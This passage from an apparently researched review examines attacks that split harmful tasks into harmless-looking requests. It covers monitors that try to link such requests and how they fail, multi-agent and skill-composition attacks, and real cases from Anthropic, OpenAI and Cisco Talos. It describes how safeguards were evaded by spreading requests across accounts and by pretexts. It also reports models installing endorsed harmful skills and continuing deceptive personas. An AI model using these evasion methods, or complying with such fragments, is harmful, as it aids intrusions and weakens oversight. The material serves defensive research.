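The final evaluation used 21 of the tasks, 2,491 of the controls and 720,000 unrelated requests from real chatbot users. The researchers kept the stream of requests fixed and varied which request for each fragment counted as the attacker's, so that each request took that role about equally often. They capped wrongful blocks at 1% for matched controls and 0.5% for unrelated requests, and chose each monitor's threshold on separate tasks. The table shows the results when the attacker had one attempt.

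| Monitor | Attack success | Matched controls blocked | Unrelated requests blocked | Within both caps? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% | 0% | Yes |
| Classifier based on word patterns | 94.6% | 1.32% | 0% | No |
| Granite Guardian, a guard model | 100% | 0% | 0.50% | Yes |
| TwinGate | 100% | 0% | 0% | Yes |
| Clustering, adapted from Brown and colleagues (2026) | 100% | 0% | 0% | Yes |
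| Cumulative monitor, adapted from Yueh-Han and colleagues | 97.6% | 0.64% | 0.14% | Yes |
| Language model given descriptions of protected tasks | 94.4% | 1.38% | 0% | No |
| Record of capabilities in neutral wording | 100% | 0% | 0% | Yes |
| Record of matches to known fragments | 93.9% | 1.42% | 0% | No |
| Perfect recognition, one record for all accounts | 0% | 22.3% | 0% | No |

The best deployable monitor within both caps let 97.6% of attacks succeed. The monitor in the last row had exact information about which fragment each request would provide. It stopped every attack, but only by denying 22% of the matched controls. When it kept a separate record for each account, it blocked no honest users and stopped no attacks, because every fragment came from a new account.

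With perfect recognition, the monitor still blocked more controls than the theoretical minimum because it had to decide on each request before later ones arrived. Someone who knew the whole stream in advance could have stopped every attack in the same set of requests by blocking 17.1% of the controls.

Five of the eight deployable monitors could already separate requests for the relevant capabilities from unrelated requests, with an AUC of about 0.97 to 0.99, so better recognition would have improved these results only a little. By the one-attempt formula, even an ideal monitor that blocked 1% of controls would leave attack success at about 94% in the full dataset. This figure is for the least protected task rather than an average, but it suggests that the cumulative monitor was already fairly close to the limit.

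Sun and colleagues also report that the monitors blocked the attacker's requests about as often as matched controls, which they take as evidence that the monitors couldn't attribute requests to an attacker. Their design made this result almost inevitable, because each request served as an attacker's request about equally often while the monitor's decisions stayed the same. The test shows what happens if attackers' requests look like honest ones, but it can't show whether they do on a real service.

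Raising the cap so that monitors could block up to 10% of matched controls reduced attack success, but the best monitor still let 68% of attacks succeed. On 11 groups of tasks that were new to the monitors, the lowest attack success was 96% with a 1% cap on matched controls and 60% with a 10% cap, even with thresholds chosen directly on these tasks. Stopping every attack required blocking 65% of the controls.

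On the same new tasks, with about 12 matched controls per fragment, attacks against every monitor within the caps succeeded at least 99% of the time with one attempt and 100% of the time with two.

### Why earlier tests gave better results

These results seem to contradict the original tests, in which Brown and colleagues' (2026) clustering monitor caught about two thirds of campaigns and TwinGate interrupted about three quarters of harmful tasks.

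Much of the difference arises because those tests lacked matched controls. In the formula, a fragment that no honest user requests adds nothing to *D*, so a monitor can block it without affecting honest users.

The retest gives direct evidence for this explanation. On the new tasks, the researchers varied the number of matched controls but kept the attacks the same. With one control per attacker request, the cumulative monitor reduced attack success to 40% in one attempt while staying within both caps. With nearly 12 controls per request, no monitor within the caps reduced attack success below 99%.

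The same point may explain why retries had such different effects. Retries barely helped the attacker in TwinGate's original test, because failed attempts stayed in TwinGate's memory. On a real service, those remembered attempts might also lead TwinGate to block honest users who want the same answers, and a cap on wrongful blocks would then require it to block requests less readily.

Bowen Sun and Chaowei Xiao worked on both TwinGate and the later study. They knew how the system worked and had no obvious reason to make it look bad, but the two studies are not independent. The retested version of TwinGate was also at a serious disadvantage because it read only the first 64 tokens, less than 5% of a typical request. After the researchers corrected this, TwinGate recognised relevant capabilities with an AUC of 0.78, but it still blocked nothing at thresholds that met both caps.

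The clustering monitor was also handicapped by its reviewing model, which had only 2 billion parameters, whereas the original used GPT-4.1 mini. The researchers had planned to try a 35-billion-parameter model but decided it would cost too much. The retest therefore doesn't show how well the original monitor would do against matched controls. The result for perfect recognition is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on the quality of any model.

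#### What a reliable link between requests adds

Unlinkable accounts explain a different gap, the one between the retest's results and those of studies in which each attacker keeps one account. Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, describe a monitor that tracks each user across sessions. Experts first list the capabilities that each type of attack requires. A language model then reads the answers from each session and records which of these capabilities they contain. The monitor combines the records from all of a user's sessions and flags the user when they cover a set share of any attack's list.

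For the bakery, the list would be ingredients, quantities and oven time. A customer who asks about ingredients ten times gets only one tick, and questions about parking don't change the list. Unlike a buffer of limited size, this record can't lose old evidence when new requests arrive.

On 336 test scenarios, Magnet caught 75.0% of attacks, compared with 44.6% for a monitor that judged each session separately. About 95% of its flags were correct, but roughly half of the scenarios were attacks, so this share would be much lower on real traffic. The harmless cases were ordinary chats and failed attacks, not matched controls. The test covered only two kinds of attack, and Magnet can't detect a kind that experts haven't listed.

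Isak and Dressman assume that the attacker doesn't spread requests across accounts. If the attacker does, each account gets a single tick. Perfect recognition fails in the same way when each account has a separate record.

### Weaknesses in the evidence

The researchers themselves found a flaw in the matched controls. Every control began with the same 162 characters, which appeared in none of the attacker's original requests. A simple classifier could therefore separate the two groups with an AUC of 0.9999. When the researchers removed the shared text, the classifier's AUC fell to 0.49, no better than guessing.

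Four of the monitors read only the first 400 characters of each request. In almost every control, those characters were all background text, so the monitor never reached the actual question. Rotating the attacker's role kept this flaw from revealing which requests were the attacker's. But the main results appear to use the original text, so they are weak evidence about how those four monitors would handle natural requests.

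The flaw probably also explains why two monitors did well in a separate check with one attempt. The word-pattern classifier cut attack success to 9%, and the record of matches to known fragments cut it to zero, but one retry raised both figures to 99%. Both monitors could separate the original fragments from the controls almost perfectly, so they may have detected traces of how the dataset was made rather than signs of attack that would exist on a real service.

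The tasks are also narrow and selected to suit the attack. All are synthetic programming tasks, and many are built in a similar way. The results cover only tasks from the 262, out of 491, that worked from start to finish without a monitor. The main measure counts an attack as successful once the service has allowed every necessary request, on the assumption that each answer is good enough. Real attackers would sometimes get faulty answers or fail to fit them together.

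The largest gap is the lack of data on real users. Public collections of conversations don't show which people combined their answers elsewhere or which accounts belonged to the same person. Sun and colleagues had to choose how many honest users wanted each fragment and how their requests were grouped. Their theorems still hold, but a provider would have to measure both on its own traffic to know how much the theorems limit its monitor.

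#### Who bears the cost

The caps also involve a choice about whose interests to protect. A provider might care about the share of all honest requests that it blocks, which is

*π* × (share of matched controls blocked) + (1 − *π*) × (share of unrelated requests blocked),

where *π* is the share of honest requests that are matched controls. In one of the simulated streams, *π* was only 0.061%. Perfect recognition blocked 25.5% of the matched controls for the new tasks, but with this value of *π* that would be only 0.016% of all honest requests, or about one in 6,400.

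Sun and colleagues object that this understates the harm a monitor does to legitimate users. Adding unrelated traffic reduces the percentage, but the same people still lose answers they need. For the bakery, these might be customers with allergies, and in security work they would often be professionals with a legitimate reason to ask. The objection is a good reason to report both figures, but it doesn't establish that 1% is the right limit for every task. A provider might accept blocking many more legitimate requests to prevent a truly dangerous task.

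### Defences outside the proof

The limits apply to a provider that can only read requests and decide whether to answer them. They don't apply if the provider has independent evidence of who will combine the answers, or if it can make the attack more expensive or the answers less useful.

#### Reliable links and costly accounts

The most direct solution is to link accounts through something harder to change than a user name. Isak and Dressman suggest payment methods, device fingerprints (technical details that identify a device), authentication tokens and network addresses, but leave for future work the question of which ones still work when an attacker adapts.

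Attackers already use many accounts. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (Anthropic, 2026) describes networks of fraudulent accounts that spread traffic across Anthropic's own service and other companies' cloud platforms. Anthropic detected one campaign to copy its models' abilities while the campaign was still active, so using many accounts doesn't always prevent detection. But such campaigns send far more traffic than a fragmentation attack needs.

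Accounts can also be cheap. *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied 513 open-source projects that repackage free access to AI services. About 19% of the routes it traced to those services could select or rotate among several accounts. Of the 62 services whose terms it examined, 35 restricted multiple accounts or repeated use of free allowances, but the existence of these projects suggests that written rules alone do not prevent the practice.

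Charging for accounts would help only if the price were high enough. In the retest on new tasks, a campaign with up to five attempts per fragment used about 3.5 accounts on average without a monitor and 5.4 against the cumulative monitor. At 10 dollars per account, the attacker would pay roughly 35 to 54 dollars per task. That might deter someone with little to gain, but not someone planning a profitable cyberattack. Limiting how many accounts one person can open would be more effective than a small fee, if the provider could enforce the limit.

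Stronger identity checks also exclude some honest users and reduce everyone's privacy. Sun and colleagues mention privacy-preserving credentials as one option. These could let people prove they meet a requirement, such as having only one account, without revealing who they are.

#### Narrower permissions

A provider can also limit each user to the capabilities their work requires. The bakery might give full recipes to its own bakers but tell customers only whether a cake contains a particular allergen. A rival with several customer accounts would then have fewer useful answers to combine. On an AI service, a verified security tester might get help with attacks on one client's systems but not on anyone else's.

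Restricting capabilities to users with verified roles works even if the provider doesn't know who pools the answers, because it limits which answers attackers can get. However, the provider has to verify each user's role, and people who can't prove that they need a capability lose access to it. An attacker might also obtain a trusted user's account.

#### Control over how outputs are used

Some answers are useful only when a program runs or an agent acts. If this has to happen on the provider's systems, the attacker can't combine the parts where the provider can't see them. A monitor could then examine the finished program instead of relying on the separate requests. The provider could also restrict the tools the program can use, or test what it does before letting it affect anything outside those systems.

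This kind of control would suit agents better than chatbots. A company can require its agent's code to run in a restricted environment, but it can't control what people do with information a chatbot has given them. The company could do a task for users instead of explaining how, but users could still share anything it did explain.

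## Studies of fragments that combine inside multi-agent systems

In a multi-agent system, several agents divide a job and pass their outputs to one another, so nobody has to collect the answers by hand. Suppose a bakery has one agent that reads files, one that writes the newsletter and one that sends email. A customer suggests a newsletter item about the best cake. The first agent opens the cake's file, which contains the secret recipe, the second turns the contents into a paragraph, and the third emails it to 2,000 subscribers. The agents have leaked the recipe, although each did only its ordinary job.

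Agents can also pass on pieces through shared memory, shared tools, or skills, which are add-on packages of instructions and code that give an agent a new ability. The pieces can also come from outside the system. In *Divide and Inject*, Lee, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that agents acted on an instruction split across retrieved content in 61.4% of attempts, averaged across seven models.

Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems and found eight recurring attack paths.

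| Path | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Composition | Agents combine inputs that are acceptable one at a time into something harmful |
| Propagation | A harmful influence spreads between agents, or stays in memory after its source has gone |
| Routing | An attacker changes which agents communicate, or which does what job |
| Coordination | Agents collude, or one of them sways a group decision |
| Steering | Other agents or stored information pull an agent away from its goal |
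| Leakage | Private information reaches someone who should not have it |
| Delegation | A request gains authority as agents hand it on |
| Shared resources | An attack on one agent disrupts services that others need |

One attack can follow several paths. The newsletter attack combines composition, leakage and delegation, because the customer could not have opened the file or used the mailing list directly. Yang and colleagues found little direct evidence on steering and shared resources.

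### Private facts divided among agents

*Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in AI agents, distinguishes inference, where someone can deduce a hidden fact from a single response, from composition, where they can deduce it only by combining two or more responses. Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025) call the second kind compositional privacy leakage, and in *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* they tested how well agents prevent it.

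They built 119 scenarios in which each agent holds one table of harmless facts. In their main example, one agent can match customer numbers to names, another can match the numbers to purchases, and a third has insurance claims. Together, the tables reveal that John, who has no diagnosed heart condition, has bought a blood pressure monitor and a cholesterol test, so he may be worried about his heart. Each agent knows what kind of facts the others hold, but not the facts themselves.

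The questioner, played by Qwen3-32B, asked the agents one question at a time and then tried to draw the conclusion. It received a correct plan for every scenario, so the test measures what agents reveal to someone who already knows what to ask. In other runs, the questioner combined answers to reach a harmless conclusion, which the agents were supposed to allow.

Patil and colleagues compared six defences:

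- **Reasoning.** The agent thinks step by step about its own table.
- **List.** The agent also has a list of sensitive combinations.
- **List and history.** It also considers earlier questions.
- **Theory of mind.** It also estimates what the questioner already knows and could work out next.
- **Self-voting.** A single agent with the list and history decides several times, and refuses if any of the decisions is a refusal.
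- **Consensus.** The agents pool their records of questions and answers, then vote. One vote against answering is enough.

Each cell of the table shows the share of sensitive inferences blocked, followed by the share of harmless inferences that succeeded.

| Defence | Qwen3-32B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 31.1% / 68.9% | 34.1% / 65.9% | 70.5% / 63.6% |
| List | 35.8% / 76.4% | 33.7% / 67.3% | 75.9% / 64.4% |
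| List and history | 29.8% / 64.4% | 39.1% / 73.9% | 92.1% / 64.0% |
| Theory of mind | 88.8% / 57.1% | 96.6% / 52.9% | 94.2% / 61.6% |
| Self-voting | 97.1% / 57.4% | 92.7% / 61.0% | 81.1% / 65.6% |
| Consensus | 86.5% / 70.2% | 89.9% / 69.7% | 88.0% / 66.3% |

With reasoning alone, Qwen and Gemini didn't distinguish between sensitive and harmless inferences at all. Qwen blocked 31.1% of sensitive inferences, so 68.9% succeeded, the same rate as for harmless ones. Some of the blocked cases were probably not refusals, because a case counts as blocked whenever the questioner fails to find the sensitive fact.

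Theory of mind blocked far more, but it also stopped more harmless inferences. Consensus kept most of the protection while stopping fewer harmless inferences, and with Gemini it had the best average of the two rates, 79.8%. These results seem to give only limited support for letting the agents see how the pieces combine, because self-voting involves no pooled records and its average with Qwen was only about 1 point below that of consensus. With GPT-5, the list and history did slightly better than consensus. With Gemini, consensus beat self-voting by about 3 points, which could easily be chance with so few scenarios. Some results may rest on even fewer, since neither figure for self-voting with Qwen is a possible share of 119, though both are possible shares of 68.

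The defenders also had advantages that they might lack in practice. Five of the six defences used a list of sensitive combinations, which somebody would have to write. Each run had one questioner, so the defenders did not have to work out which requests belonged together. The tests included no matched controls, such as a doctor with a good reason to know about John's heart.

Agents can leak secrets within a few turns. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026) followed 970 interactions between agents for up to 20 turns. A protected value leaked in 311 of them, and in 188 of those the first leak came between the first and third turns. The study found no evidence of sustained accumulation. In such interactions, a monitor that waits for a long record would often act too late. In the scenarios of Patil and colleagues, by contrast, no single agent holds the sensitive conclusion, so it always takes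 at least two answers to reach it.

### Skills that are harmless alone

Marketplaces usually check skills one at a time. Xie, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition*, tested three ways in which skills that pass such a check can cause harm together:

- **Capability flow.** One skill finds something and another acts on it. A search skill locates the recipe, and a publishing skill posts it on the bakery's website.
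- **Trust transfer.** A review skill gives a reassuring verdict, and the agent then installs a harmful skill that it would otherwise have rejected.
- **Authorisation confusion.** The agent mistakes a remark for permission. A skill notes that a refund request "appears documented", and the agent pays it.

They ran the tests in simulated environments and counted a trial only if the harmful change happened. The table gives averages across models, with the range for individual models in the last column.

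| Mechanism | Models | Harm in the comparison condition | Harm in the combined condition | Range when combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability flow | 9 | 0–1.4% | 33.6% | 0–91.5% |
| Trust transfer | 5 | 1.1% | 83.9% | 25.2–100% |
| Authorisation confusion | 10 | 15.7% | 34.0% | 7.3–88.4% |

Trust transfer produced the clearest result. Claude Opus 4.5 installed the harmful skill in all 401 trials with the endorsement and in none of the 401 without it.

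The near-zero comparison rates for capability flow are of limited use because a trial succeeded only if one skill found a target and another acted on it, which a search skill can hardly do alone. The differences between models are more informative. With the same pairs of skills and neutral instructions, DeepSeek-V4 completed the harmful chain in 91.5% of trials and Claude Opus 4.5 in none.

The evidence on authorisation confusion is weaker still. Xie and colleagues highlight a 71.8% increase in risky approvals, from 15.7% to 27.0%, but this came from adding related background to the task, with no earlier skill involved. In 52 cases that met a stricter standard, plain findings from an earlier skill raised the rate of risky approvals only from 14.6% to 18.4%, while related background alone raised it to 35.1%. Stronger advice from a skill raised it to 39.6%.

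#### How the number of paths grows

Xie and colleagues define the risk of one path through a set of skills as

*r* = *a* × *q*,

where *a* is the probability that the agent follows the path and *q* is the probability of harm if it does. If the agent follows a path in 10% of tasks and a fifth of those end badly, *r* is 2%. For all paths of *k* skills, they estimate the risk that at least one causes harm as

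*R*ₖ = 1 − (1 − *r̄*ₖ)^*N*ₖ,

where *r̄*ₖ is the average risk of a path and *N*ₖ is the number of paths. With *n* skills that can follow one another in any order, *N*ₖ grows roughly as *n*ᵏ. There are *n*(*n* − 1) ordered pairs, for example, and *n*(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2) ordered triples. The next table assumes an average risk of 1 in 10,000 per path.

| Skills | Paths of two | Estimated risk | Paths of three | Estimated risk |
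|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 0.9% | 720 | 6.9% |
| 20 | 380 | 3.7% | 6,840 | 49.5% |
| 40 | 1,560 | 14.4% | 59,280 | 99.7% |

Quadrupling the number of skills to 40 multiplies the number of three-skill sequences by about 82, to 59,280. A marketplace that can review 40 skills by hand cannot review that many sequences.

The rise in risk is much less certain than the rise in paths. Xie and colleagues call the formula an approximation and don't claim that real failures are independent. The formula also assumes that the average risk stays constant as skills are added, which is doubtful. If an agent follows only one path of three skills per task, the values of *a* must add up to 1 across all paths. Each extra path then makes the others less likely on average, and the total risk depends on how dangerous the chosen paths are rather than on the number of paths.

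Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *When Safe Skills Collide*, looked for dangerous pairs of skills in a real marketplace, ClawHub. Of 1,520 skills, 651 passed their individual check, giving 211,575 possible pairs. An automatic scanner flagged 22.25% of these pairs because their combined abilities matched a forbidden pattern, such as reading files and sending data over the internet. Human review of 200 sampled matches suggested that only about 18% were real risks. From this, the researchers project that around 4% of all pairs are risky, assuming that the matches for any one pair tend to be right or wrong together.

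A risky pair of skills gives an agent the means to do harm, but the agent still has to use them. Wang and colleagues made the same explicit request for a forbidden action with different skills installed. Models agreed in 11 of 18 trials with a risky pair, 12 of 18 with an unrelated pair and 17 of 18 with no skills, so the skills didn't make these models more willing. But a model that would refuse an explicit request may still carry out the same action in harmless-looking steps.

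### Why checking each agent is not enough

*Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) proves that safety is not compositional, meaning that a system can be unsafe even when every agent in it is safe. The proof uses two simple kinds of agent. A sender only sends its own number to another agent. A receiver runs a forbidden program if it gets a message containing its own number, and otherwise does nothing. Sender 1 and receiver 1 are each safe alone but unsafe together, while sender 1 and receiver 2 are safe together.

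This also means that no list of approved agents can be drawn up so that a pair is safe exactly when both agents are on it. Sender 1 and receiver 2 are safe together, so both would have to be on the list. The same is true of sender 2 and receiver 1. But then sender 1 and receiver 1 would both be on the list, and that pair is unsafe.

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) had already proved a similar result about capabilities. Two agents may together reach a forbidden capability that neither can reach alone, if that capability requires something from each.

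These proofs show that safe agents can form unsafe combinations, but not how common such combinations are. An operator could still keep a cautious list of approved agents. Excluding every receiver from the list would guarantee that no listed pair runs the forbidden program, but it would also reject some harmless systems. No check on individual agents can rule out every unsafe combination without also rejecting some harmless ones.

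Franco and Gershenson also describe running a program "in pieces". Suppose the forbidden program doubles a number and adds three. One agent doubles the number and sends the result to another, which adds three. Neither agent has run the forbidden program, so a monitor that sees only one of them finds nothing wrong, even if it can recognise that program perfectly. A monitor that reads every agent's context could put the two halves together. It would still have to recognise the forbidden program, as a monitor of a single agent does, and this is hard because many different programs do the same thing. Franco and Gershenson also warn that the agents may belong to different parties.

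### What the owner of the whole system can check

The bakery is better placed to stop such a leak than the company that supplies its model. The supplier may process three unremarkable requests without learning that they belong to one newsletter, and it can't monitor answers that someone combines elsewhere. If the bakery runs all three agents, it can record every file they open and every message they exchange, and hold the newsletter until a check is complete. It also knows what its secrets are and who may have them, so it can forbid recipe text in outgoing mail without guessing why anyone wants it, whereas the supplier has to decide whether a stranger's question about sugar is honest.

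Yang and colleagues describe two kinds of defence that use this position. One tracks whose authority an action carries, so that a customer's suggestion can't be carried out with an employee's right to open the recipe file. The other tracks provenance, meaning where data came from, so that the recipe is still treated as secret after another agent rewords it. Both work only if this information survives every handover. Yang and colleagues also warn that blocking one route doesn't protect the system if another remains open, and that stopping an attack doesn't undo changes it has already made to memories or permissions.

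*AGATE* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) checks authority and provenance separately. Suppose a document tells the bakery's agent to copy a "check value" from a file to the website, and the value is really the code for the safe. Even if the agent has permission to read the file and edit the website, AGATE can stop the transfer because it keeps a record of the protected text. It uses fixed rules, so a persuasive message can't get a forged approval accepted. But because it recognises data by matching text, rewriting the text got past the check in one test. The system also denied actions in 6 of 11 harmless file-processing scenarios.

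In *SafeFlow*, Dai, Ying and colleagues (2026) describe a defence that uses a language model to follow meaning as well as exact text. It labels risky material, copies the labels from agent to agent and holds irreversible actions until it has examined the whole workflow. They compared it with three defences that judge only prompts or pending actions. The figures are averages over four benchmarks.

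| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | False-positive rate | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.3% | 1.4% | 95.0% |
| AutoDefense | 45.7% | 16.7% | 80.5% |
| AegisLLM | 30.0% | 10.5% | 85.9% |
| GuardAgent | 27.5% | 9.9% | 86.5% |
| SafeFlow | 12.7% | 5.9% | 90.6% |

SafeFlow's results are the best experimental support here for checking the whole workflow, because it stopped more attacks and interfered less with harmless work. But the benchmarks cover prompt injection, jailbreaks, risky code and harmful web tasks, and many of those attacks may be visible in a single request, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from connecting fragments. Attack success against SafeFlow also rose to 19–32% when the researchers added jailbreaks. The workflows had only 3 to 10 steps.

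Strict rules can block legitimate work. In *SPA* (2026), information-flow control, which restricts where labelled data may go, prevented all 949 attacks in one test, though only four had succeeded without it. It also reduced the share of useful tasks completed from 53% to 29%. The controls often rejected plans that passed untrusted text to a sensitive tool, which many legitimate tasks require. *APPA* (2026) reports a better balance, with no successes in 720 attacks and 64% to 77% of useful work preserved. In the same study, a competing policy did not check the route from memory to the user, and 103 of 150 attacks through memory succeeded. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) adds that tracking information precisely through text that a model has rewritten remains difficult.

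Few studies isolate the effect of having several agents. Yang and colleagues found that in 21 of 44 evaluations, a single agent could have faced the same attack, but only six evaluations made that comparison. The set of agents stayed the same throughout 42 of the 44, and the other two let a single administrator's system create a limited number of new ones. The results therefore apply best to a business that runs its own agents. If the bakery's file-reading agent passes text to a marketing firm's agent, the bakery can label the recipe as secret, but it depends on the firm to keep and obey the label.

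## Reports of split tasks on deployed services

Researchers played or programmed the attackers in most of the experiments so far. Since 2025, AI companies and security firms have also described real attackers who divided their work into harmless-looking requests.

These reports are based partly on inference. A provider can read the requests and answers and knows some details about the user accounts, but it usually has to infer who the users are, what they want, and what they do with the answers elsewhere.

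To get past a model, attackers can split a request or lie about who they are, and they often do both. A rival baker could split the request for the recipe into harmless-looking questions, or ask for the whole recipe while claiming to be a food inspector. A defence that links the questions can expose the split request but not the false identity.

### The 2025 espionage campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation the company detected in mid-September 2025. The attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. In their system, some instances of Claude directed others. The system divided each intrusion into technical tasks that looked legitimate in isolation, tracked progress,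 and combined the results of many sessions.

Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. In one, the attackers had Claude search a technology company's databases and sort the stolen data by its value to them. Anthropic also found signs that the attackers later handed their access to other teams. Claude sometimes made their work harder by inventing results, such as passwords that didn't work.

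Other parts of the account are inferences. Anthropic attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group but does not publish its evidence. It also estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, based on the pace and volume of requests, which reached several per second.

Anthropic calls role-play "the key" to getting Claude's cooperation. The operators claimed to work for legitimate security firms that were testing defences. Splitting the work hid the wider plan from the agents that did the individual tasks. The attackers used both methods, so we can't tell from this case how well either would have worked alone. However, they would need an excuse for a task such as trying stolen passwords on other systems, even if the model saw nothing else. The instances that directed the others presumably also knew too much of the plan for splitting alone to deceive them. In the test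 attack that Brown and colleagues (2026) modelled on this campaign, the provider could not see the directing model.

Anthropic says it eventually detected the attack because the activity was sustained. Its investigators then spent ten days working out the attack's extent, banning accounts as they found them. Anthropic doesn't explain how it connected the sessions or how long the attackers had been active before detection. Several requests per second is an unusual pace, and an attacker who needed only a few answers would not have left this clue. Anthropic afterwards improved its classifiers for cyberattacks and started work on detecting autonomous attacks earlier and on investigating distributed ones.

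In September 2026, Anthropic reported that this method had spread to every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to lone individuals. Anyone can now download attack frameworks that provide much of the same structure.

### Logs from attackers' computers

Anthropic can report only the campaigns it detects. *Keep going bro, you've got this*, published in August 2026 by Cisco's security research group, Talos, instead analyses records of prompts that tools such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini leave on a user's computer. Hackers had accidentally exposed these records online, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026). The records can therefore include attacks that no provider noticed.

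Talos found that splitting risky work across sessions and files was effective at bypassing the models' safeguards. False or unverified claims also worked, and Talos lists these first. Many users said they owned the system they were targeting. Others described their work as a hacking competition or a bug bounty, in which a company pays people to report flaws. Mascellino (2026) emphasised splitting in the headline *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks*, but Talos gives no counts that would support ranking it above false claims.

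The clearest case of splitting in the logs is Hephaestus, a toolkit that ran intrusions without human help over several months. It had more than a dozen specialised agents and 15 playbooks, each for one stage of an attack, and no agent received the whole objective. Cisco Talos found that the operators had broken into several systems, mainly in Southeast Asia, and found little or no sign that the models had resisted.

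Talos infers that splitting explains the lack of resistance, since safeguards that judge each request alone rarely react to a small fragment. This is plausible, but the logs don't show whether the same tasks would have met more resistance if given whole. The logs are also better evidence about refusals than about monitors, because a log on the attacker's computer would show a refusal but probably not a silent flag in the provider's systems.

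Models resisted in some of the other cases. One responded with suspicion to a user who was building a tool to overwhelm websites with traffic and who seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android TVs, but by then it had already supplied the basic tool. Another user met refusals, switched to an uncensored model and finished the work there, so the safeguarded model would have added little uplift for that job.

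### Split tasks that providers found

Anthropic's September 2026 report comes closest to comparing whole and split requests. An Iranian user developed malware and fake login pages aimed at people in Iran, using free accounts across 16 one-person organisations. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests. Anthropic's safeguards were less consistent when the user split the work into pieces that looked like ordinary web development and spread them over later, smaller sessions.

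As in the DecompBench tests of agents, splitting the task seems to be the main reason the model complied. However, Anthropic gives no refusal rate for the split requests, and they may have differed from the direct ones in other ways. Anthropic saw the user build and test the tools but did not see them use Claude to attack anyone.

OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes a similar case. ChatGPT refused direct requests for malicious code, so the users asked for building blocks that were harmless on their own. OpenAI observed a small number of accounts returning to the same code in different conversations. It inferred that one Russian-speaking operator managed the accounts and "likely assembled" the pieces into malware, but it couldn't verify what happened outside ChatGPT.

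OpenAI also found no evidence that the answers gave these users anything they couldn't have obtained from public sources, so although splitting got them past the refusals, it may not have helped them much. Part of the evidence about who they were came from their posts about their activities on a criminal group's Telegram channel, which a monitor that reads only ChatGPT traffic would not have seen. OpenAI's *Phishing and scripting support* describes other users who asked for routine pieces of code over several sessions and gradually worked towards simple malware.

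In the most serious split task in Anthropic's report, a group in northern Yemen used Claude to develop guidance software for rockets and missiles. The group gave several instances of Claude separate roles, hid what the software was for, and spread the work across sessions so that no single session revealed the full purpose. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many but not all of the group's requests.

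The group also test-fired a guided rocket. Anthropic infers that the test failed, because within hours the users asked Claude to help find out what had gone wrong. This shows how a later request can reveal the purpose of earlier ones, though here it came after the launch. Anthropic has no evidence that the group produced a working weapon.

#### Harmless-looking requests without deliberate splitting

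Requests can look harmless one at a time even if nobody split them on purpose. A procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau used Claude to find suppliers and write requests for quotes, probably for Russian government and defence customers. Anthropic calls each request "individually mundane", but purchasing normally consists of such requests. The manager did use a pretext, but on the suppliers, who received misleading descriptions of the buyer.

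The manager also had Claude write briefings that openly described how to evade European trade controls. A monitor that read the account's whole history would therefore have had explicit evidence as well as the pattern of requests, though careful attackers would keep such documents off the account.

In another case, a Chinese studio used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake personas that chatted with at least 25,000 real dating-app users in two weeks. Anthropic reports that the deception was not visible inside any exchange, because the instructions read like those of an ordinary companion app. The harm came from telling users that the personas were real people. The studio used a pretext rather than a split task, and the harm was not completely hidden. In a few of the exchanges that Anthropic sampled, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning but still replied in character.

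Some attackers split work only because it is faster. One Chinese-speaking espionage group had a lead agent assign reconnaissance to many other agents working in parallel, as honest developers do with large programming jobs. A provider can see that the work was split but has to infer whether the split was meant to hide anything.

### Campaigns with thousands of accounts

The largest cases Anthropic has reported involve distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Distillation is common and legitimate, but Anthropic forbids other companies to copy its models this way. Companies that do so collect the answers and train on them where Anthropic can't see, so this is a form of pooling. Many of their requests are ordinary questions, though others openly try to extract Claude's hidden reasoning.

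The table shows four of the campaigns in Anthropic's September report. The last column is a rough average that assumes every account was active throughout the period.

| Company | Accounts | Requests | Period | Requests per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | more than 3,500 | nearly 3 million | 1 day (the peak) | about 860 |
| Zhipu | 273 | 770,609 | 10 days | about 280 |
| Xiaomi | more than 1,500 | more than 400,000 | 20 days | about 13 |
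| Moonshot | 5,380 | almost 300,000 | 10 days | about 6 |

Anthropic observed the accounts and their traffic, and from these it attributed the campaigns to the companies with high confidence.

An ordinary user might send six requests a day. According to Anthropic, Moonshot was secretly passing its own customers' requests to Claude, so its traffic also consisted of ordinary questions. A monitor that judged each account separately would have seen little evidence of misuse. Anthropic instead searches metadata for signs that accounts belong to the same network, and tries to trace the network to an organisation so that it can act against all the accounts together.

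These cases show that a provider can link thousands of accounts when a campaign is large enough, but a fragmentation attack needs far fewer requests and may leave much less evidence.

An account in these networks can also serve more than one person or company. Some of Alibaba's accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Another account relayed requests for more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. One customer used Claude to write a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. A monitor that treated this account as one user would have mixed that customer's requests with those of the others.

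### How many campaigns go unnoticed

The reports show that attackers split tasks on real services, and that providers have exposed some of these attackers by linking their activity. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) says that connecting accounts and patterns of behaviour has revealed links between operations that seemed unrelated.

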